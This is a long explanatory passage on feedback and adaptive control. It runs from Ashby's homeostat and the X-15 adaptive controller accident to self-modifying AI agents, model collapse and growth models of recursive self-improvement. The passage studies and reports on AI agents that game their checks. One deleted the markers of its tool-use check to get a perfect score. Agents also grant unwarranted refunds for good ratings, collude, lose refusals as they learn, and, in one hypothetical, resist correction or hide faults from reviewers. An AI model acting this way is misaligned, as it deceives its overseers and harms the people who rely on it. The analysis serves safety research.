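Random search works for four units, but Ashby calculated that it becomes hopeless for large systems whose parts must all be right at once. Suppose each part has an even chance of being right at each trial. If one wrong part forces every part to start again, success takes 2ᴺ trials on average for N parts. If the system can get one part right before starting on the next, it takes only 2N trials on average. It takes even fewer if all the parts search at the same time and each keeps its setting once it is right.

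| Number of parts | All must be right in the same trial | One part at a time | All search together, each keeping its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10²² years | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 8 seconds |

Ashby concluded that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can adapt more or less independently. The nearly decomposable systems that Simon described meet this condition better than densely connected ones, where a part that has just found a good setting may lose it when its neighbours change theirs.

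The homeostat's slow loop could not change the bounds on the magnets, which Ashby had set himself. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends ultrastability for AI agents that work on long tasks, but its slow loop revises the bounds when an agent keeps violating them. That may be right if the task has changed. But widening the bounds also ends a violation without correcting the agent's behaviour, much as the railway with the drifting goal kept its gap at 3 points while its service got worse. The slow loop can refer the matter to a human overseer. Without that step, the design has no way to distinguish a revision the task requires from one that only ends the violation.

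### Controllers that adjust their own gain

Engineers began to build adaptive controllers in the 1950s because aircraft had started to fly at a wide range of speeds and altitudes. Hovakimyan recalls in *L1 Adaptive Control* that no fixed gain suited all of these conditions. One answer was *gain scheduling*, in which the controller measures the flight conditions and looks up a suitable gain in a table. An adaptive controller instead adjusts its gain according to how well it is performing.

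Suppose a deviation x grows by itself at a rate a that nobody knows, while a regulator removes it at rate k:

rate of change of x = (a − k)·x

The regulator raises its own gain for as long as there is a deviation in either direction:

rate of change of k = x²

To check that this works, choose any constant K greater than a and define

V = x² + (k − K)²

V changes at the rate 2x²(a − k) + 2x²(k − K), which simplifies to −2(K − a)x². This is negative unless x is zero. Since V can never rise, neither the deviation nor the gain can grow without limit, and the deviation shrinks toward zero. The regulator reaches a high enough gain without anyone measuring a. The method of proof, finding a quantity that can only fall, comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, teaches it before introducing adaptive controllers.

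### Small disturbances and neglected dynamics

The proof assumes that nothing else disturbs the system. If a steady disturbance adds D to the rate of change of x, the rate of change of V gains a term of 2Dx. When x is small and has the same sign as D, this term is the larger of the two and V can rise. The deviation also never quite reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising.

In the simple model this does no harm, because no gain is too high. In a real system with a delay, the gain eventually reaches the limit at which swings grow. Suppose a is zero, the delay is one minute and the gain starts at 1 per minute, below the limit of about 1.57. A disturbance of 0.1 degrees a minute holds the deviation near 0.1/k, so the gain rises by about 0.01/k² a minute and reaches the limit after 96 minutes. With half the disturbance, this takes about six and a half hours. Once the swings begin to grow, they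 increase x², so the gain rises faster.

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in 1985 that several published adaptive controllers had this weakness. The controllers' stability proofs assumed that the model had the same structure as the real system. In a well-known example, the model had a single slow response and was stable at any gain. The simulated system also had a part, left out of the model, that responded about 15 times faster, and the system became unstable above a gain of about 17. Rohrs and his colleagues found that a regularly oscillating command at certain frequencies could drive the gain up without limit, as could a small persistent disturbance at any frequency, including a constant one.

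Every real system has some fast behaviour that its model omits and some disturbance that never stops, so the proofs did not cover the conditions in which anyone would use the controllers. The result shows that an adaptive controller can work well for hours and then become unstable even though nothing outside it has changed, but it does not show that every such controller must fail.

### Sixty-five flights of the X-15

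The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that could fly above most of the atmosphere. A given movement of its tail had almost no effect at the top of the flight and a strong effect lower down, so the best gain changed greatly within minutes. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the 65 flights it made with this controller.

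The controller compared the aircraft's turning rate with the rate the pilot had commanded, and moved the tail to reduce the difference. A device called the gain changer raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This kept the gain as high as stability allowed, and designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. The controller was reliable. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft, mainly because it damped unwanted motion earlier in the descent.

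The gain changer estimated how close the loop was to instability indirectly, from the size of the oscillation in one frequency band. Electrical noise, turbulence and quick stick movements also produced signals in that band, so the gain fell when there was no danger of instability. Slack in the mechanical controls absorbed small oscillations, so the gain drifted too high until a larger disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook.

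Large commands caused the worst errors. They drove the electronics to their limits, so the gain changer could not detect the oscillation and raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces could move at only 26 degrees a second, too slowly to follow the commands. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no capacity for roll control. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control of the aircraft in roll.

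### The accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the last of these flights on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required tests of this equipment under flight conditions. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers could see that the data from the aircraft had become erratic, yet they kept telling him that he was in good shape.

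The aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path. Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets while his main instrument was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally. The evidence suggests he read it as if it were in its normal mode. He also left the adaptive controller on, although procedure was to disengage it. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported that he was in a spin.

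Adams came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The oscillation continued as the air grew denser, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft broke up and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

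Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented it, and that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The controller was therefore the last of several failures, and engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

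### A modern redesign

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, paused there near its peak altitude, and then went into a spin while the gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking that investigators had reported, or Adams's recovery from the spin.

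They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and simulated the same failure again. The new controller starts from gains calculated in advance for each flight condition and adapts only to correct the error that remains. It also calculates how much of that error comes from tail surfaces that have reached their limits and excludes that part when it adapts, so it doesn't raise the gain to command movement that the tail cannot produce. In the simulation, the aircraft recovered and completed its flight.

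Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers, but their simulation doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested the new controller against the 80 per cent loss, which they chose as a failure the electrical fault could have caused. The simulated aircraft was flown by a simple automatic pilot, which could not misread an instrument. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, find that the electrical and instrument failures strongly affected Adams's decisions. A better controller might have saved him in the dive, but the simulation can't show that it would have kept him out of the spin.

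### Other remedies

Engineers have also changed the adjustment rule so that the gain leaks away slowly and settles instead of rising for ever. In the earlier example, a leak of 0.6 per cent a minute would hold the gain at about 1.2, below the limit of 1.57. But if the disturbance doubled, the gain would settle at about 1.9 and the loop would become unstable. A fixed ceiling would keep the gain below the limit however large the disturbance, but the designer would have to know the delay to choose it. Both remedies restrict how far the regulator can adapt, and both require the designer to know something in advance about the conditions it will face.

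Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that their combination of scheduled gains and adaptation keeps every quantity within bounds if the commands vary slowly enough. Hovakimyan advocates separating the speed of adaptation from the robustness of the loop. Her method filters out fast changes before they reach the controls, so the controller can adapt quickly without immediately applying every adjustment.

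Pilots adapt as well. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that NASA's flight tests of newer adaptive controllers revealed a risk that pilot and controller would correct against each other and oscillate. The system it evaluates responds by weakening the pilot's commands and changing the feel of the stick to alert the pilot. NASA kept working on adaptive control after 1967. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, was to use an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15's.

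### Whether a system keeps its goal

The MH-96 could change its gain but not its goal of matching the turning rate the pilot commanded. A program that can rewrite any part of itself might also change its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid changing its goal, because that goal is more likely to be met if future versions of the system still pursue it.

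In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, an agent has a *utility function*, which gives everything that has happened so far a score from 0 to 1, and a *policy*, which chooses actions. Each action can also replace the utility function or the policy. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total score, where later scores count less.

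Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects to win 60 per cent of its games if it keeps its original utility function, and 5 per cent if it replaces it, because it would then have no reason to choose good moves. The table shows the value per game that three kinds of agent would calculate.

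| Agent | Utility function used to score future games | Policy assumed to choose future moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because the new utility function gives every future game the maximum score. The ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing the moves. It therefore sees no difference between the options and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent recognizes that its successor would play badly, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will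 perform just as well by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and chooses perfectly. A real program would have to estimate the effects, and small errors could accumulate. If each modification independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survived 1,000 modifications would be about 37 per cent. Researchers have since tested programs that modify themselves by trial instead of proof.

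The theorem also protects only the utility function, which acts as a set point. This fits Ashby's advice to look for what stays fixed, but if the designers wrote the function badly, the realistic agent would preserve the mistake and resist their attempts to correct it. It might even switch off its own learning if learning would change the function. It could also leave its goal untouched but tamper with the chess software so that it reports wins that never happened, in effect creating its own faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems.

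### Wiener on machines faster than their supervisors

People who want to correct a machine also need time to do it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine even though they made it. Checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only after it had finished its task.

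He argued that human control is itself a feedback loop, so an off switch is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they send him no information about his position. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The machine does what its program specifies, but the program measures bottles made instead of bottles sold, so the owner may go bankrupt with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

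The delay limits can put rough numbers on this warning, though the calculation here is only an illustration and does not come from Wiener. Suppose the effects of a machine's fault double at a steady rate, and human reviewers remove a fixed share of the effects they last measured. By the 1/a rule, this can work only if the total delay from measurement to correction is less than 1.44 doubling times.

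| Time for the fault's effects to double | Longest delay at which proportional correction can work | Growth during a three-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43 days | 7 per cent |
| 7 days | 10 days | 35 per cent |
| 1 day | 35 hours | 8-fold |
| 6 hours | 9 hours | About 4,000-fold |

A three-day review therefore works only if faults take more than about two days to double. Suppose the machine speeds itself up, and each upgrade halves the doubling time of its faults. If that time starts at 30 days, it falls to 15, 7.5, 3.75 and then 1.9 days. The review still works after the third upgrade but fails after the fourth, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

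Human review can be safer or less safe than this loop. Reviewers can shut a machine down instead of correcting it in proportion to its error, much as a government can impose a lockdown. They can also require approval before the machine acts. The time they take to review then slows the machine instead of letting the fault grow, but an owner with faster competitors will be tempted to drop the requirement.

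Other faults do their damage in a single step, such as an irreversible order, so no later correction can help. The calculation also treats the fault as passive, but an agent that protects its goal, like the realistic agent, might act to keep reviewers from measuring the fault.

Speed also doesn't help reviewers who misread what they see. The X-15's ground controllers had almost three minutes of erratic data before Adams reported the spin, which was enough time to abort the mission. When the adaptive controller began its final oscillation, only 17 seconds were left.

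## Experiments with AI systems that train on their own output or modify themselves

The X-15's adaptive controller always took measurements from a real aircraft, but a language model trained on an earlier model's text may have no access to the human writing it is supposed to imitate. AI researchers have tested this feedback loop, as well as loops in which a program rewrites its own code or keeps notes on what earned it rewards.

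### Training on model output

In the simplest version of the loop, a model learns from a sample of text and writes a new sample, and the next model learns only from that, with nobody judging the text in between. Suppose a word occurs once in a million words, and each model learns the word frequencies in its sample exactly, then draws the next million words at random from those frequencies. The chance that the word is missing from the new sample is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, no later model can recover it. If it appears twice, the next model learns that it is twice as common, so the frequencies of surviving words drift at random from one model to the next.

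When each model is trained on the previous model's output, a word that occurs once in the original data is more likely than not to have vanished after two generations. For a word that occurs ten times, this takes about 27 generations, and for one that occurs a hundred times, nearly 290. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data.

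Numerical data lose their spread in a similar way. If one generation overestimates the variance by 50 per cent and the next underestimates it by 50 per cent, 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance remains. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero, even though each estimate is right on average. They called the general process *model collapse*, in which rare cases disappear first and the whole output narrows later.

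One experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every short block of that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They scored each generation by its *perplexity* on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's data included a random tenth of the original text, performance worsened only slightly. The models given some original text also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

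A simple feedback calculation suggests why a tenth could be enough. Suppose each generation adds an independent error of typical size 1 to the deviation it inherits. Without real data, the typical deviation grows as the square root of the number of generations and reaches 10 after a hundred. If real data act as negative feedback with a gain of 0.1, they remove 10 per cent of the inherited deviation each time. The variance of the deviation, V, then settles where V = 0.81V + 1, which gives a variance of about 5.3 and a typical deviation of about 2.3.

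### Replacing or accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web usually joins old text instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Errors on unseen stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely *synthetic* (model-written) stories still got worse, though more slowly.

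They also proved that accumulating data limits the error in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's output replaces the data, each generation adds one unit of squared error, the amount produced by one fit to real data. If data accumulate, generation i supplies 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, generation i adds 1/i units, and the sum grows without limit. The table gives the total squared error in these units.

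| Generations | Data replaced | Growing set, latest model's output only | Real and synthetic data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where errors still rose slowly and the pictures lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention another team that used a different type of model and much less data, and saw rapid deterioration despite accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so the language experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

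### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later papers disagree partly because they use "collapse" differently. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that predictions of catastrophe rest on a misreading of the evidence. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that accumulated data can keep errors bounded and still produce a worse model than real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes researchers who argue that accumulation only delays collapse, and others who found that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

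Like a constant sensor error, a small share of bad data can limit further progress while doing very little damage. Suppose a researcher averages her readings, and 0.1 per cent of them are 10 units too high. Her average is 0.01 units too high, however many readings she takes. She won't notice this while her random error is a whole unit. Once she has enough readings to cut the random error to 0.001 units, the bias is ten times as large, and more data of the same mixture barely help.

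Studies agree more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) qualifies the first point for networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model draws only on stable sources. Collapse depends on whether errors can reach the model from one without such sources.

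In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) built a detector for synthetic text and found that further training on such text did not make a model less accurate at the small scale they tested. Their synthetic text was only one generation old or written by hand, so the test couldn't detect errors that build up over many generations. They also found a risk in filtering out more text than was synthetic.

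The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that a series of models degrades when the models' own output replaces outside data. It doesn't settle how much synthetic text harms a large commercial model whose developers keep old data and filter new data.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Because such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a test.

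The agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can change the program around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and if it looks promising, it continues to a total of 200. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

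A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates an improvement, but the standard error of a 50 per cent score on 200 tasks is only about 3.5 points, far too small to explain a 30-point gain.

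The improvements also carried over to a newer language model and to benchmarks the agents had not trained on. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original program's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5 per cent, so some of its improvements must have been specific to Polyglot.

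Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler designs for comparison. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. In the full design, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, but later versions recovered. The archive let the system continue from these weaker versions without losing the better ones.

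The agents could not change the language model, the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents, which are the kind of fixed parts Ashby advised looking for. Some other systems relax these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit their own procedure for making changes. The original design assumed that an agent with a high coding score would also be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this assumption by guiding its search with a measure based on whole lines of descendants.

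### A perfect score without a repair

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model, given very long inputs, sometimes wrote out a test run with passing results without running anything. They had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The highest score, 2, required real tool use and no imitations every time the program called the model.

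One agent scored 1.67 by improving its logs and removing imaginary tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect score of 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer find imitations. The model still invented test runs.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when agents could see that code. But the check also depended on markers that the agents could edit, so it was a sensor inside the system it measured. A search that selects only by score would select the agent with the disabled check, as Goodhart's law suggests. The researchers discovered the trick because the archive preserved every change to the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when agents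 carried out an attack during an evaluation, they seemed to do so mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for changes that a performance score would miss. They studied agents that improve by retraining their language model, storing memories, collecting tools or rearranging their *workflow*, the sequence of steps they follow in a task. The table shows how two coding agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after learning from ordinary programming tasks, and again after the researchers added an instruction meant to restore safety.

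| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent with memory had written notes on strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. The experiment compares it with an agent that has no notes, so it can't show whether the content of the notes or the longer prompt reduced refusals.

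The improved workflow's structure can explain its lower refusal rate, because it made three separate attempts and chose the best. Suppose the model refuses on each attempt 36.3 per cent of the time, as before, and the final step always chooses an answer over a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). The observed figure was 5.6 per cent. This assumes that the refusals are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows how a system can become less safe even when the underlying model stays the same.

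Retraining had a more gradual effect. Some models set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. They became less safe over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. For one of these models, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

A customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It stored each conversation with the customer's rating, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable at first, then became much less safe at the test after the 60th conversation. In the preceding ten conversations, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The rating was a proxy for good service, and the company that paid for the refunds had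 no influence on it.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented histories in which a shortcut had worked well. The models then behaved unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, or 51.4 per cent when told to treat the histories only as references. None behaved unsafely in these tests without a history. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the test shows how models respond to misleading experience, but not how often they would acquire it.

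The tool experiments show less about change over time. On average, eight models created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, and the best of six models rejected only 7 per cent of outside programs that contained hidden malicious code. These are serious weaknesses, but the agents may have had them from the start.

### Rewards, habits and collusion

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose past choices and rewards were added to their prompts, while the language models stayed the same. In one task, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, for which it lost 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, for which it lost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by at least about 42 percentage points on an easy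 problem, or 10 on a hard one.

The agents worked through zero to five rounds of easy problems, then took a test of hard ones. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had extra training to encourage tool use. One was trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and tool use.

| Model | Tool use with no easy rounds | Tool use after five | Hard problems solved with no easy rounds | Hard problems solved after five |
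|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Han and colleagues interpret this as a tipping point at which alignment gives way to self-interest. Tool use clearly fell in the Qwen models, but accuracy rose and fell between rounds. The DPO model, for example, solved 43.3 per cent of problems after two rounds and 52.2 per cent after three. Neglecting a useful tool after a run of easy problems also looks more like a bad habit than a conflict with human wishes.

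Their collusion experiment is a better example of tipping. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude, then saw the result. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by a fifth; otherwise it shrank by a fifth. The other agents' capital stayed the same. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread, even among models trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Han and colleagues call this decline negative feedback, but in control-loop terms both outcomes come from positive feedback, because success attracts more colluders and failure drives them away.

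In the example described in detail, five agents colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight. Their reasoning refers to sharing information, so they may have treated the choice as ordinary cooperation rather than rule-breaking.

The results were more encouraging in a third task, in which groups of agents with opposing roles negotiated over a number for six rounds. The original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned roles, but the model with DPO training stayed close to its role. The effects of training before deployment therefore lasted in at least one of these feedback loops, though it ran for only six rounds.

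### When behaviour outlasts a visible correction

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) argues that undoing a harmful change to an agent may fail because the agent can change in several layers. Its written description of itself is easy to read and restore. Its memory is also readable, but the memory's effect on behaviour is harder to judge, and changes to the model's parameters are harder still to interpret. Tallam claims that important changes can happen faster than overseers can observe them. Reviews should therefore keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing.

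A preliminary experiment tested part of this argument. Tallam changed an agent's description from careful to decisive, let it store memories of users who wanted quick and confident answers, and then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another language model scored the agent's answers to five difficult business questions. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the description was restored. The share of the change that remained was

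(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This may not be a fault, because an agent that remembers its users' preferences has some reason to follow them. The experiment also doesn't show an agent changing itself without permission, because Tallam edited the description.

A follow-up used ten tasks, two small models from different companies and no AI judge. It measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. Nearly 80 per cent of the change remained after the description was restored. But for GPT-4o-mini, the distance was 0.153 with the new description alone and 0.149 with the original description plus memories. The memories were 50 general technical questions and answers, so almost any addition to the prompt might have moved the answers this far. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from that of a changed prompt.

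Neither experiment compared the speed of change with the speed of review, so the claim that a system can change faster than it can be observed remains untested. The experiments came closer to testing the behaviour of a stock, in this case the agent's accumulated memories. Restoring the description stops the agent from forming more memories under the altered one, but doesn't remove those it already has. A faster review would leave less to undo, but even a late review could work if it also cleared or corrected the memory.

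### Outside data, proxies and delay

Model collapse results from losing outside data. Each model can match its training set well while the training set drifts away from the original text, and fitting the latest sample more carefully will not reveal the drift. The mathematics agents had a related problem. Their rewards were accurate, but their experience contained only easy problems, so they needed more representative experience.

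The agents deleted markers and issued unnecessary refunds because they were scored on proxies for their goals. In both cases, more rounds of learning from the same score would reinforce the fault. A second measurement that the agent couldn't influence, such as the cost of refunds or an independent record of tool use, could reveal it.

Delay may have contributed to some of these failures, but the experiments don't show how much, because none of them varied the time between a harmful change and its correction. Researchers could adapt the refund experiment to measure this by testing the agent after every conversation in some runs and after every twenty in others, and restoring its earlier memory whenever safety declined. If delay matters as control theory predicts, the agent should stay safer in the runs with frequent tests.

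The clearest stable improvement came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had an outside test and could return to earlier versions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models also stayed stable when their training data still included the original data. Shao and colleagues' workflow had an outside test of its coding, but the workflow became less safe while the system searched for better coding scores. An outside test corrects only what it measures, so adding refusals to the score would bring safety into the feedback loop, but it would also make the refusal test another proxy that agents could learn to satisfy.

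## Self-improvement as a feedback loop: growth models and measurements

The later agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were better at improving themselves than the original agent, although the language model inside them never changed. If AI systems also help to build the next language model, each generation could be better than the last at building its successor. Several researchers have modelled this loop to work out when it would speed up or fade.

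### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

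This is a positive feedback loop, because better machines are better at designing machines. But the total improvement is still limited if each improvement leads to another only a fixed fraction of its size, as with the late orders that overtime kept bringing back. Good's argument doesn't show that each improvement would lead to one at least as large.

The argument also leaves out the delay in building and testing each new machine, bottlenecks such as experiments that a cleverer designer can't hurry, and the rising difficulty of further improvements, since designers tend to find the easy ones first.

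Even feedback that never weakens does not necessarily cause explosive growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) studies a capability I that grows at a rate of a·Iᵖ, where the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. The table uses a starting capability of 1 and a = 0.1 per year.

| Exponent p | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 |
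|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Each doubling of capability takes longer than the last if p is 0.5, and the same time if p is 1. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite after 10 years. Jafari and his co-authors prove that capability becomes infinite in a finite time for any p above 1, provided the equation keeps holding. No real quantity becomes infinite, so at some point the equation would stop holding because of limits on power, chips or data.

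### Gain against rising difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds delay and rising difficulty to the loop. He treats the whole research organisation as the system, including its people and computers. Its capability, x, is a logarithmic measure of how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of research tasks, so a constant speed on this scale means that costs fall by the same percentage every year. The speed of progress is

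r · f(x) · (boost from AI)

Here r is baseline productivity, which depends on staff, money and computing power. The factor f(x) falls as the easy discoveries run out. The boost depends on capability at a time τ earlier, because an improvement can help with research only once it is part of a working successor system.

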